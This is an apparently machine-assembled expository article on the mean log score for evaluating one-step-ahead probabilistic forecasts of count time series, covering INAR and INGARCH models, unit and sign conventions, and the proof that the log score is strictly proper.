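# The mean log score and rolling one-step-ahead forecasts for comparing models of count time series

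## Count series and the forecasts that models make of them

The mean log score is a measure for choosing between statistical models of a count series, a sequence of observations over time that each take a value of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Typical examples are monthly crime reports and weekly cases of a disease. An analyst fits each candidate model to past counts, calculates the probability it gives to every possible value of the next count, and, once that count is observed, takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The analyst repeats this along a later stretch of the series and averages the logarithms to get each model's mean log score. Models of counts differ mainly in how they produce these probabilities.

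A count series records the number of events in each period, such as daily hospital admissions or stock-market transactions per minute (Liboschik, Fokianos and Fried, *tscount*, 2017). Many series have much lower counts. In *Bayesian Predictions of Low Count Time Series*, McCabe and Martin (2004) studied the monthly number of workers in one part of British Columbia's logging industry who were collecting benefits for burn injuries over ten years. About 84% of the values were 0, 15% were 1, and none exceeded 2. Other series have a variance larger than their mean (overdispersion) or more zeros than the standard distributions allow for. *Joint semi-parametric INAR bootstrap inference for model coefficients and innovation distribution* (2025) lists both among the usual difficulties of modelling counts.

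### Why a single number is not enough

Analysts often ignore the discreteness of counts, fit a model built on the normal distribution, and round its forecast to a whole number. Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019) calculated how much accuracy this loses in *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes*. For a process with a mean between 1 and 5 and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring counts, the rounded forecast's expected absolute error was 1.5 to 3 times that of the forecast from the true count model. The difference shrinks as the mean rises but was still noticeable at a mean of about 10.

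A proper count model removes that error, but a forecast of "2" is still only one number. In *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, a talk on retail sales, Kolassa (2016) showed several simulated series that all had an expected value of 2 and pointed out that a forecast of 2 would not help anyone set a safety stock. The right stock depends on how often demand runs far above 2, which differed between the series.

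Adding a range to the forecast does not fully solve the problem either. With continuous data, one can construct an interval that covers the next observation with 95% probability. With discrete data this is usually impossible, because including a value adds its whole probability to the coverage. *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis, 2025) gives an example with six possible values, 0 to 5, whose probabilities are 0.58, 0.20, 0.11, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. The set {0, 1, 2} covers 89% and {0, 1, 2, 3} covers 98%, and no choice of values gives 95%.

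A forecast should report the probability of every possible value of a future count instead of a single number. These probabilities make up the model's predictive distribution. The one-step-ahead forecast is the predictive distribution for the next observation, given all earlier observations. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) uses "forecast" to mean the predictive distribution. A user who needs a single number can choose one from the distribution, based on how serious different errors would be.

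### The Poisson and negative binomial distributions

Most predictive distributions for counts start from the Poisson distribution. If its mean is μ, the probability of the count y is

P(Y = y) = e^(−μ) μ^y / y!,  for y = 0, 1, 2, …

The single parameter μ is the mean and also the variance, so a Poisson distribution cannot represent overdispersion. The negative binomial distribution can. It has a mean μ and a second parameter, the size φ, which is positive but need not be a whole number:

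P(Y = y) = [Γ(φ + y) / (Γ(φ) y!)] · (φ / (φ + μ))^φ · (μ / (φ + μ))^y.

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The variance is μ + μ²/φ, so a small size φ means strong overdispersion, and as φ grows without limit the distribution approaches the Poisson. The same formula can be derived from a Poisson distribution whose mean is μ times a random, gamma-distributed factor with mean 1 and variance 1/φ.

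The difference matters most for large counts. Kolassa compared a Poisson distribution with mean 0.4 and a negative binomial with the same mean and size 0.2, whose variances are 0.4 and 1.2. The probability of a count above 3 is 0.00078 under the Poisson and 0.026 under the negative binomial, about 34 times as high. The negative binomial also has a higher probability of 0 (0.80 against 0.67), offset by a lower probability of 1.

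### Integer autoregression

A series needs more than one fixed distribution, since the next count usually depends on those before it. Integer autoregression (INAR) treats the count as a population that loses some members and gains others. In its simplest form,

yₜ = α ∘ yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where the symbol ∘ stands for binomial thinning: each of the yₜ₋₁ individuals counted last time survives with probability α, independently of the rest. The term εₜ is the number of new arrivals, often Poisson. McCabe, Martin and Harris (2010), in *Efficient Probabilistic Forecasts for Counts*, recommend the family for anything that behaves like a queue or a stock of goods. Benefit claims fit the description well, because this month's claimants are last month's who have not yet recovered plus the newly injured.

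An observer sees the total and not its two parts. To find the probability of a next count y after a last count x, one therefore adds up all the ways of reaching y, from no survivors to as many as possible:

P(y | x) = Σ C(x, k) α^k (1 − α)^(x−k) · g(y − k),  summed over k = 0, …, min(x, y).

C(x, k) is the number of ways to choose k survivors out of x, and g is the distribution of arrivals. For the burn claims, McCabe and Martin quote earlier estimates of α = 0.240 and a Poisson mean of 0.134 for the arrivals. After a month with no claimants, the formula gives a count of 0 a probability of 0.875 and a count of 1 a probability of 0.117. After a month with one claimant, a count of 0 requires that this person leave and nobody arrive, which has probability 0.76 × 0.875 = 0.665. A count of 1 can happen in two ways, and its probability rises to 0.299.

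Replacing the Poisson arrivals with negative binomial ones lets the model represent overdispersion. Gorgi (2016), in *Integer-valued autoregressive models with survival probability driven by a stochastic recurrence equation*, let the survival probability α change over time. In his model, a large count after a large count raises α, and a small count after a large one usually lowers it. He applied the model to a series of crime reports.

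### INGARCH models

In the other large family the analyst writes an equation for the conditional mean, the expected next count given the past, and then puts a Poisson or negative binomial distribution around it. The simplest common version is

μₜ = c + b yₜ₋₁ + a μₜ₋₁.

The expected count is a constant c, plus a share b of the last count, plus a share a of the last expected count. Suppose c = 1, b = 0.3 and a = 0.5. If the expected count for a month is 4 and the actual count is 6, the expected count for the next month is 1 + 1.8 + 2 = 4.8. Because each expected count depends on the one before it, a high count affects the forecasts for many periods, but by less each time. The constant must be positive, a and b must not be negative, and a + b must be below 1 for the series to settle around a stable level (5 in this example). The model is called INGARCH, for integer-valued GARCH, after a finance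 model with a similar equation for the variance. Versions without the past expected counts are called INARCH.

This linear equation can only represent positive dependence. Liboschik and colleagues also describe a version for the logarithm of the mean, which allows negative dependence and makes it easier to include outside influences such as the weather. Newer variants change the equation in other ways. Andrews and Balakrishna (2025), in *Softplus and Neural Architectures for Enhanced Negative Binomial INGARCH Modeling*, add a neural network to a negative binomial model to handle series whose behaviour drifts moderately.

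INAR and INGARCH models can have the same expected value at every step and still make different forecasts, so comparing only their expected counts may not distinguish them. Take an INAR model with α = 0.5 and Poisson arrivals with mean 2, and a Poisson INARCH model with c = 2 and b = 0.5. After a count of 10, both have an expected next count of 7. The INARCH forecast is a Poisson distribution, so its variance is also 7. In the INAR model, the survivors contribute a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the arrivals contribute 2, for a total of 4.5.

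### Plugging in estimates or averaging over them

All these formulas contain unknown parameters. Forecasters usually estimate them, generally by maximum likelihood (the values under which the observed series was most probable), and insert the estimates as if they were the true values, which gives a plug-in predictive distribution. Liboschik and colleagues note that estimation adds uncertainty, which their package's prediction intervals leave out. Faymonville and colleagues make the same objection to reporting a full plug-in distribution on its own. They propose choosing a set of values that matters to the user, estimating its probability, and putting a confidence interval around that probability.

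The Bayesian alternative accounts for uncertainty about the parameters by averaging the predictive distributions for all their plausible values. Each distribution is weighted by the posterior probability of its parameter values, which is how credible they are given the data and the analyst's prior assumptions. Averaging widens the forecast, but by less as data accumulate, as a simple case without dependence in time shows. If ten independent Poisson counts add up to 20, the plug-in forecast is a Poisson distribution with mean 2 and variance 2. Under a common vague prior, the averaged forecast is a negative binomial with mean 2 and size 20, whose variance is 2.2. With 200 counts that add up to 400, the variance would be 2.01.

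The gap between the plug-in and averaged forecasts can be small on a real series of moderate length. For the burn claims, McCabe and Martin averaged over the parameters and over three possible distributions of the arrivals. Using all 120 months, they estimated the probability of no claimants in the next month at 0.864. The plug-in estimate was 0.875, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.812 to 0.937. *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions* (2015) cites as well known the theoretical result that the averaged forecast has the smaller Kullback–Leibler risk one step ahead in large samples. This risk is the expected amount by which a forecast's log probability falls short of that of the true distribution.

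Averaging over parameter values takes more computation than using a single estimate. McCabe and Martin could average on a grid because their models had only two or three parameters, but larger models require simulation. *An efficient method of posterior sampling for Poisson INGARCH models* (2026) addresses faster simulation for the Poisson INGARCH family. Most software and applied papers plug in parameter estimates instead of averaging.

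### Data already seen and data not yet seen

A model can fit its data very well and still forecast badly. Every extra parameter gives the fitting procedure another way to fit chance variation in the sample. For instance, the Poisson is a limiting case of the negative binomial, so a negative binomial model fitted by maximum likelihood can never do worse on the data used for fitting than a Poisson model with the same equation for the mean, even if the Poisson model is true. According to *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field's methods, measuring performance only on the data used for fitting will "inevitably lead to over-fitting" and to complex models.

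The solution is to test forecasts on observations that were not used to fit the models. McCabe and Martin estimated their models on the first 118 months and kept back the last two, which was enough for an illustration but far too few to rank models. In each month, the version with binomial arrivals assigned a higher probability to a count of 1 than the other two did. The observed counts were 1 and then 0, so its forecast was slightly better than theirs in the first month and slightly worse in the second. Ranking the models requires a much longer held-out part, a later stretch of the series on which the analyst scores the forecasts, usually re-fitting the models along the way.

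### Why the usual error measures suit counts badly

Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, argued that several of the most popular measures of error for single-number forecasts are "inherently unsuitable for count data". His argument starts from the textbook fact that the median of a distribution minimizes the expected absolute error, while the mean minimizes the expected squared error. The two coincide when the distribution is symmetric, but they differ for low counts, whose distributions are skewed.

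A Poisson distribution has median 0 whenever its mean is below about 0.69. Kolassa used means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6, and in all three cases a forecast of 0 has the lowest expected absolute error. At a mean of 0.6, always forecasting 0 has an expected absolute error of 0.60, while forecasting the correct mean has one of 0.66. A shop that chose its forecasting method by mean absolute error would therefore forecast zero sales. Measures that only rescale the mean absolute error, such as the mean absolute scaled error, have the same problem.

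The burn claims show how much information this loses. Under the INAR estimates above, the probability of a 0 is 0.875 after a count of 0, 0.665 after a 1 and 0.505 after a 2, so the median is 0 in all three cases. Absolute error therefore cannot distinguish a model that captures the dependence between months from a rule that always forecasts 0.

Percentage errors fare worse, because they divide by the observed count and are undefined when it is 0. Some software drops those periods, which for the burn claims would mean discarding 84% of the data. A "symmetric" variant divides by the average of forecast and outcome. The textbook chapter *Error measures* explains that this gives an error of 200% at every zero, for any positive forecast. Even without zeros, the ordinary percentage error favours forecasts that are too low. The chapter gives the example of a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5.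 Forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected percentage error of 71%, while forecasting 2 gives 52%.

Homburg and colleagues, however, choose the median on purpose, because it is always a possible count while a mean of 0.6 is not, and the absolute error is the right measure for a median. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which the choice of measure made only small differences, though the study did not focus on counts. Kolassa's objection is strongest for low, skewed series and for users who need the mean.

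Expected squared error is smallest when the point forecast is the mean. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) notes that the organisers of the M5 forecasting competition, whose data included many series of sporadic sales, used a scaled version of squared error for point forecasts. But squared error evaluates only the mean of a forecast distribution. The Poisson and negative binomial distributions with mean 0.4 also have the same median, so neither absolute nor squared error can distinguish them, although a count above 3 is about 34 times as likely under the negative binomial. Distinguishing them requires a score computed from the forecast probabilities.

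## The mean log score: formula, sign and units

The log score uses only one of the probabilities in a forecast, the one for the count that occurred. If P is the predictive distribution and y the observed count,

log score = −log P(y),

with the natural logarithm. A model that gave the observed count a probability of 1 scores 0. The score is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1 and 4.61 for 0.01, so lower is better. The mean log score over n held-out observations is the ordinary average,

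mean log score = −(1/n) Σ log Pₜ(yₜ),

where Pₜ is the one-step-ahead forecast for period t and yₜ is the count in that period.

Suppose one model forecasts a Poisson distribution with mean 4, another forecasts a negative binomial with mean 4 and size 2, and the observed count is 3. The Poisson probability of 3 is e⁻⁴ × 4³ / 3! = 0.195, which gives a score of 1.63. The negative binomial probability is 4 × (1/3)² × (2/3)³ = 0.132, which gives a score of 2.03. The Poisson model's score is better by 0.39. If the count had been 10, the probabilities would have been 0.0053 for the Poisson and 0.0212 for the negative binomial. The scores would have been 5.24 and 3.85, so the negative binomial's would have been better by 1.39.

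The log score also differs between the two distributions with mean 0.4, which have the same absolute and squared errors. When the count is 0, the Poisson scores 0.40 and the negative binomial 0.22. When the count is 4, they score 7.24 and 4.50.

### Turning scores back into probabilities

Few people have a feel for a number like 2.03, but it is easy to undo the logarithm. Since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities,

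exp(−mean log score) = (P₁(y₁) × P₂(y₂) × … × Pₙ(yₙ))^(1/n),

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the observed counts. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), a survey, calls this quantity "forecast skill".

The geometric mean can rank models differently from the ordinary average. If the two counts above, 3 and 10, both occur, the Poisson model has the higher average probability (0.100 against 0.076) but the lower geometric mean (0.032 against 0.053), because one very small probability greatly reduces a product. The mean log scores are 3.44 for the Poisson and 2.94 for the negative binomial.

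A difference between two scores corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. In the first example, the difference of 0.39 means that the Poisson probability was exp(0.39) = 1.48 times as high. A difference between mean scores corresponds to a ratio of geometric means of the probabilities. A model that is better by 0.39 on average need not have given the higher probability in most periods.

The product in the formula is the probability that the forecasting method assigned to the whole held-out sequence, because each one-step-ahead probability is conditional on all earlier counts. A small average difference in score therefore becomes a large ratio of probabilities over a long series. If two models differ by 0.05 per forecast, the observed sequence of 100 counts is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under the better model.

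Converting to probabilities also helps catch mistakes. *Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) describes a user whose model of data with 22 categories had log probabilities of around −461 per observation, or a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Giving all 22 categories the same probability would have scored 3.1, so the code had to be wrong. The corrected version scored about 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10, compared with 0.045 when all categories are equally likely.

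### Two sign conventions

The logarithm of a probability is never positive. Some authors put a minus sign in front of the mean log score and treat it as a penalty, while others omit the sign and treat the score as a reward. Gorgi averages the log probabilities over 100 forecasts of crime reports without changing the sign, so higher is better in his tables. His best one-step-ahead value is −2.73, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.065 and would be a penalty of 2.73 under the other convention.

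The two main R packages for count series give the log score as a penalty. The tscount package returns −log P(y), averaged over the observations unless the user asks for individual scores, and RDocumentation's *scoring* describes the package's scores as "penalties that should be minimised". The surveillance package has a function called logs, which Meyer and Paul document in *scores*. It takes the observed counts, the forecast means and, for a negative binomial, the size, and returns one penalty per observation.

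Papers on the same kind of data can give the log score opposite signs. *A Comparison between Markov Switching Zero-inflated and Hurdle Models* (2023) averages −log P(y) over periods and districts and prefers the model with the lowest value. *Bayesian Inference of Mixing and Transmission Heterogeneity in Stratified Disease Surveillance Models* (2026) subtracts the simpler model's score from the proposed model's and takes a positive difference to favor the proposed model. With the first paper's sign, a positive difference would favor the simpler model. The second paper also scores a whole array of counts by their joint probability, so its totals grow with the size of the array.

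*A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases* (2025) uses the reward convention but scores the probability of a range of counts rather than a single count: 0 on its own, then 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and so on. This makes any forecast look better, so scores for ranges are not comparable with scores for single counts. Under the Poisson distribution with mean 4, the range 1 to 5 has a probability of 0.767, so an observed 3 would get a penalty of 0.27 instead of 1.63.

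### Names, logarithm bases and the factor of 2

Forecasters of weather and climate often call the log score the ignorance score. According to *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts*, Roulston and Smith introduced it in 2002 with logarithms to base 2, which give a result in bits. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2014) uses the natural logarithm, which gives nats, so the name does not determine the unit. Dividing nats by log 2 = 0.693 gives bits, so the difference of 0.39 nats is 0.57 bits. The unit matters when interpreting a difference as a ratio. In an example from *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020), an advantage of 3 bits means 2³ = 8 times the density on the outcome. An advantage of 3 nats would mean about 20 times.

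Bayesian statisticians usually say log predictive score or log predictive density. Strictly, the expected log predictive density (ELPD) is a theoretical quantity, the value a model would reach on average for new observations. Vehtari notes that people also use the abbreviation for counts, although counts have probabilities, not densities. Software estimates the ELPD by leaving out data, and it sums the results instead of averaging them. A suffix shows what was left out, for example "loo" for one observation at a time and "lfo" for the future. Of these two, only "lfo" matches one-step-ahead forecasting.

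*Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data* (Czado, Gneiting and Held, 2009) lists the "predictive deviance" among the scores suitable for counts. A deviance usually includes a factor of −2, as do many information criteria. Vehtari traces this factor to the time when most analysts used maximum likelihood. For a normal distribution with known variance, −2 times the log density is the squared error, apart from constants. Doubled differences in log likelihood also have a convenient large-sample distribution in tests of nested models. Vehtari sees no benefit in keeping the factor, because neither property holds in general for Bayesian models with finite data.

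| Reported quantity | Usual form | Conversion to the mean log score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | (1/n) Σ log P(y) | change the sign |
| Ignorance in bits | −(1/n) Σ log₂ P(y) | multiply by 0.693 |
| ELPD estimate | Σ log P(y) | change the sign, divide by n |
| Deviance scale | −2 Σ log P(y) | divide by 2n |

For 100 forecasts, a mean log score of 2.73 thus corresponds to an ELPD estimate of −273 and to 546 on the deviance scale.

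### Probabilities and densities

The log score of a count cannot be negative, because no probability exceeds 1. For a continuous quantity, the score uses the density at the observed value, which can exceed 1 and make the score negative. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has a density of 3.99 at its mean, which gives a log score of −1.38. Densities also depend on the unit of measurement. Recording a quantity in thousands instead of single units multiplies every density by 1,000 and lowers every score by 6.9, although the forecast has not changed.

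This becomes a problem when an analyst compares a count model with a normal model fitted to the logarithms of the counts. Suppose the normal forecast for the logarithm has mean log 4 and standard deviation 0.5, and the count is again 3. The density at log 3 is 0.676, so the score is 0.39. This is much lower than the Poisson forecast's 1.63, but the difference doesn't show that the log-scale model is better, because its score comes from a density for the logarithm and the Poisson score comes from a probability for the count.

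One way to repair the comparison is to calculate the probability that the continuous model gives to each integer, treating a count of 3, for example, as the interval from 2.5 to 3.5. On the log scale this interval runs from 0.916 to 1.253 and has a probability of 0.221, which gives a score of 1.51. The log-scale model still beats the Poisson on this observation, but by 0.12 instead of 1.24.

The other method is to convert the density of log y into a density of y. The slope of log y is 1/y, so the conversion divides the density of log y by y, which adds log y to the penalty. In the example this gives 0.39 + 1.10 = 1.49, close to the exact 1.51. The direction of this change-of-variable term is easy to get wrong. A user in the forum thread *Jacobian correction to likelihood of transformed response* asks why the correction to the log density involves log y and not y. Since the logarithm of 0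 is undefined, analysts with zeros in their series often model log(y + 1), and the term is then log(y + 1). The interval method is safer for low counts, where the density can change a lot between consecutive integers.

Leaving out the term can give two versions of one model very different scores. *LOO-CV on transformed data* fits a model to 30 observations, writing the model once for y and once for log y. The two versions describe the data identically, but their ELPD estimates are −102.50 and −46.57, or mean log scores of 3.42 and 1.55.

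Vehtari (2024), in *Nabiximols treatment efficiency*, works through a similar case with real counts from a trial of a treatment for cannabis dependence. Each count is the number of days on which a participant had used cannabis in the previous 28. He fitted a normal model to the raw counts and another to the same counts rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The rescaled version appeared better by 914 in total log score. One day corresponds to 0.093 on the new scale, so he multiplied each density by 0.093 to recover the probability of an integer, and the advantage almost disappeared.

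For raw counts the interval has width 1, so the normal density at an integer is a good approximation to the integer's probability, provided the density is fairly flat across the interval. A normal model of unscaled counts can then be compared directly with a count model. The normal model still gives some probability to impossible values. For one participant, the approximate probabilities of 0 to 28 days added up to only 0.954. In the full comparison, a beta-binomial model, a count model that allows overdispersion, beat the normal model by about 540 in total log score.

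### Why levels differ between series

Even a forecaster who knew the true distribution could not foresee each count. The expected log score of the true distribution, known as its entropy, is the best that any forecast can achieve on average, and it depends on the size of the counts. For a Poisson distribution the entropy has no simple formula. Adell, Lekuona and Yu (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Entropy of the Poisson Law and Related Quantities*, derive bounds that give, for a large mean μ,

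entropy ≈ ½ log(2πeμ) − 1/(12μ) − 1/(24μ²).

The first term dominates, so multiplying the mean by ten adds about 1.15 to the best attainable score. The score rises because the standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean. As the mean grows, the probability spreads over more values and each value becomes less probable. The approximation fails for small means, where one sums the entropy's terms directly.

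| Poisson mean | Best expected log score | Corresponding geometric mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 2.56 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 3.72 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 4.87 | 0.008 |

A mean log score is therefore of little use for judging a model unless one knows the series. For the monthly burn claims, a forecaster who gave 0, 1 and 2 their overall frequencies every month would score about 0.48 on the same data. Gorgi's best model scored 2.73 on crime reports that averaged 9.3 a month. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, report a mean log score of 7.71 for the best forecasts of weekly influenza-like illness in Switzerland, which were typically off by well over a thousand cases. The crude rule for burn claims has by far the lowest score only because its series is the easiest to predict.

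The same difficulty affects other measures of forecast quality. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, call it the "naïve scaling trap" and show it with retail sales from the M5 competition. They built artificial forecasts so that sales followed a Poisson distribution around each forecast rate, which made the forecasts equally good in every department. The mean absolute error was nevertheless 0.90 in a food department with average sales of 2.45 and 0.24 in a hobby department with average sales of 0.32. Dividing by average sales reversed the order, to 0.37 and 0.77. Either measure could therefore have misled a manager into thinking that one department's forecasts needed more work than the other's.

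To solve this, they sort the forecasts into groups with similar predicted rates, typically five groups for each tenfold increase, and calculate what a perfect Poisson forecast would achieve in each group. They sort by the prediction, not the outcome, because selecting periods with high sales after the fact would make even a perfect forecast look too low. To grade the remaining gap, they calculate what the measure would be if sales were more variable than the Poisson forecast allows. At a rate of 10, where the Poisson variance is also 10, a variance of 18 marks an "excellent" forecast and a variance of 136 an "unacceptable" one. These grades are a convention that the company can adapt to its industry.

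Tichy and colleagues apply the method to absolute errors and to the ranked probability score, another measure for whole distributions, but not to the log score. The method extends easily to the log score, with the Poisson entropy as the benchmark in each group. For example, mean log scores of 2.70 at rates near 10 and 3.86 at rates near 100 are both 0.14 above their benchmarks, even though the scores differ by more than 1.

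The benchmark is valid only if no forecast can be more precise than a Poisson distribution. Tichy and colleagues defend this assumption as an approximation for groceries, because most customers buy a single unit of an item. At the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, 87.5% of items sold were bought as single units. The assumption does not hold for a series in which many individuals carry over from one period to the next. In the earlier INAR example with an expected count of 7, the true forecast has a variance of 4.5 and an entropy of about 2.2, compared with 2.4 for a Poisson distribution with the same mean, so a good model of such a series can score better than the benchmark.

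Comparing models on the same counts avoids most of these difficulties, and Tichy and colleagues call it the least problematic use of such measures. The unavoidable part of the expected score is the same for every model of the series, so it cancels in the difference between two models' scores.

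## Why the true distribution gets the best expected score

Comparing models by their scores makes sense only if better forecasts can be expected to score better. At the very least, this must hold for the best possible forecast, the distribution that the next count really follows. Call that distribution Q, with probabilities q(y), and suppose a model forecasts the distribution P, with probabilities p(y). If S(P, y) is the penalty when the count y occurs, the expected penalty is

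S(P, Q) = Σ q(y) S(P, y),  summed over all counts y.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, which reverses the inequality.

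Q can also stand for what a forecaster believes. Propriety then means that she cannot improve her expected score by reporting a different distribution, which is called hedging. Propriety also matters when an analyst tunes a statistical model to get the best score, because tuning to an improper score can move the forecast probabilities away from the true ones.

### The proof for the log score

The expected log score of the forecast P is −Σ q(y) log p(y). Adding and subtracting the same sum with log q(y) splits it into two parts:

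−Σ q(y) log p(y) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)].

The first part is the entropy of Q, which no forecaster can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the forecast probability, with each count weighted by its true probability. The log score is therefore strictly proper if the divergence is never negative and is 0 only when P = Q.

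Jensen's inequality proves this. The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. Applied to the ratios p(y)/q(y), with weights q(y) and over the counts that can occur, the inequality gives

Σ q(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] ≤ log Σ q(y) · p(y) / q(y) = log Σ p(y) ≤ log 1 = 0.

The left-hand side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least 0. The first inequality is an equality only if p(y)/q(y) is the same for every count that can occur, and the second only if the forecast probabilities of those counts add up to 1. If both conditions hold, the ratio is 1, so P = Q.

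Suppose the true probabilities of the counts 0, 1 and 2 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A forecaster who reports these probabilities has an expected log score of 1.030, which is the entropy. An overconfident forecaster who reports 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an expected score of 1.122, so the divergence is 0.092. She does better than the true distribution when the count is 0, which happens half the time, scoring 0.36 against 0.69. Her worse scores on the other two counts outweigh this gain. Too little confidence also worsens the expected score, which is 1.099 if each count is given a probability of one third.

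The divergence changes when we swap the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. If the truth were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and someone reported 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence would be 0.085 instead of 0.092.

In a count series, the true distribution changes from one period to the next because it depends on the past. The proof still works at each step, with Q as the true distribution of the next count given all earlier ones. Waghmare and Ziegel include a general version of this result, in which a proper score has its lowest expected value when a forecaster reports the distribution of the outcome given whatever information she has.

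Choosing parameters to minimize the average log score is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. An analyst who fits count models by maximum likelihood and compares them by the mean log score therefore uses the same criterion for both steps, on different parts of the series.

### Scoring the probability itself

Without the logarithm, the score is just the probability the forecaster gave to the observed count. This linear score is not proper. In the example, the true distribution scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 on average. The overconfident report scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.43, and a forecast that puts all the probability on 0 scores 0.50. The best strategy is to put all the probability on the most likely count, however uncertain that count is. The ordinary average of forecast probabilities, which ranked a Poisson forecast with mean 4 above a negative binomial on the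 counts 3 and 10, is a linear score and has the same defect.

We can fix the linear score by doubling the forecast probability of the observed count and subtracting the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. The result is the quadratic score, or Brier score, written here without a constant and so that higher is better.

| Probabilities reported for 0, 1 and 2 | Expected log score (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) | Expected quadratic score (higher is better) |
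|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the truth) | 1.030 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.122 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| one third each | 1.099 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.50 | 0 |

Statisticians have also proposed improper criteria for choosing models. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the predictive model choice criterion, which adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. The variance term is meant to penalize vague forecasts, but a forecaster can avoid it by claiming to have no uncertainty. In the example, the true distribution has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.61, so reporting it gives an expected penalty of 1.22. Claiming to be certain of a 1, which has a probability of only 0.3, reduces the expected penalty to 0.70.

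### How the theory developed

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and he proposed the quadratic score for this purpose in 1950. Good introduced the log score in 1952. In 1956 McCarthy was the first to state the concept of propriety clearly, and he described all proper scores for a finite number of outcomes. The word "proper" apparently came later, in a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Savage used these scores in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. In a 2007 article, Gneiting and Raftery extended McCarthy's description to outcomes of any kind.

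The simplest case is an event that either happens or does not. Plotted against the true probability of the event, the expected penalty of a fixed report is a straight line, and the expected penalty of an honest report is a curve, called the entropy of the score. The score is proper if each line touches the curve where the report equals the true probability and never falls below it. The tangent lines of a curve that bends downwards everywhere meet this condition, so every such curve produces a strictly proper score. If q is the true probability, the curve −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) produces the log score and q(1 − q) produces the quadratic score.

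There are thus infinitely many proper scores, so propriety alone is no reason to prefer the log score. The choice can affect the result. Every proper score gives the true distribution the best expected score, but Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, and candidate models of a real series are nearly always imperfect. With the same true distribution as before, compare the overconfident report with one of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The second report does better under the quadratic score, with an expected loss relative to the truth of 0.035 against 0.060. The overconfident report does better under the log score, with a divergence of 0.092 against 0.143, because the second report gives the count 2 only a quarter of its true probability.

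### Locality

A score is local if it depends only on the probability of the count that occurred. The log and linear scores are local, but the quadratic score also uses the sum of all the squared probabilities. Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under smoothness conditions, every proper local score is essentially the log score. In the general form that Gneiting and Raftery quote, the reward is a log p(y) + f(y), where a is not negative and f does not depend on the forecast. The term f(y) is the same for all models, so it cancels in comparisons.

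The logarithm follows from requiring the true distribution to have the lowest expected penalty. Let the penalty be s(p(y)), where p(y) is the forecast probability of the observed count y and s is a smooth function. If the forecast that matches the true distribution q has the lowest expected penalty, then moving a tiny amount of its probability from one count to another must leave the expected penalty unchanged, to a first approximation. So q(y) s′(q(y)), where s′ is the slope of s, must be the same for every possible count. With three or more counts, the probability of one does not fix the probability of another, so x s′(x) must be the same constant for every probability x. The only functions with this property have the form s(x) = −c log x + d.

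This result requires at least three outcomes. With only two, the probabilities are always x and 1 − x, so the condition is only that x s′(x) equals (1 − x) s′(1 − x), which the quadratic penalty (1 − x)² also satisfies.

*In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019) credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill with an earlier version of the result for a set of separate outcomes. It also proves the result without assuming that the score is differentiable, which had been the main technical condition.

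### Should near misses count?

Bernardo's case for locality was that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to what turned out to be true, or to a small interval around it. The likelihood principle also supports this view. Under that principle, the evidence that data provide about competing models depends only on the probabilities the models gave to those data, so how a model distributed the rest of its probability among counts that never occurred is irrelevant.

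*Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* uses betting to interpret differences in log score. Suppose one forecaster sells tickets that each pay 1 if a particular count occurs, and prices each ticket at her probability for that count. A second forecaster divides all his money among the tickets in proportion to his own probabilities. Each round multiplies his wealth by the ratio of his probability to hers for the count that occurred. If his probabilities are the true ones in the example and hers are the overconfident ones, his wealth grows in the long run by a factor of e^0.092 per round, or about 10%.

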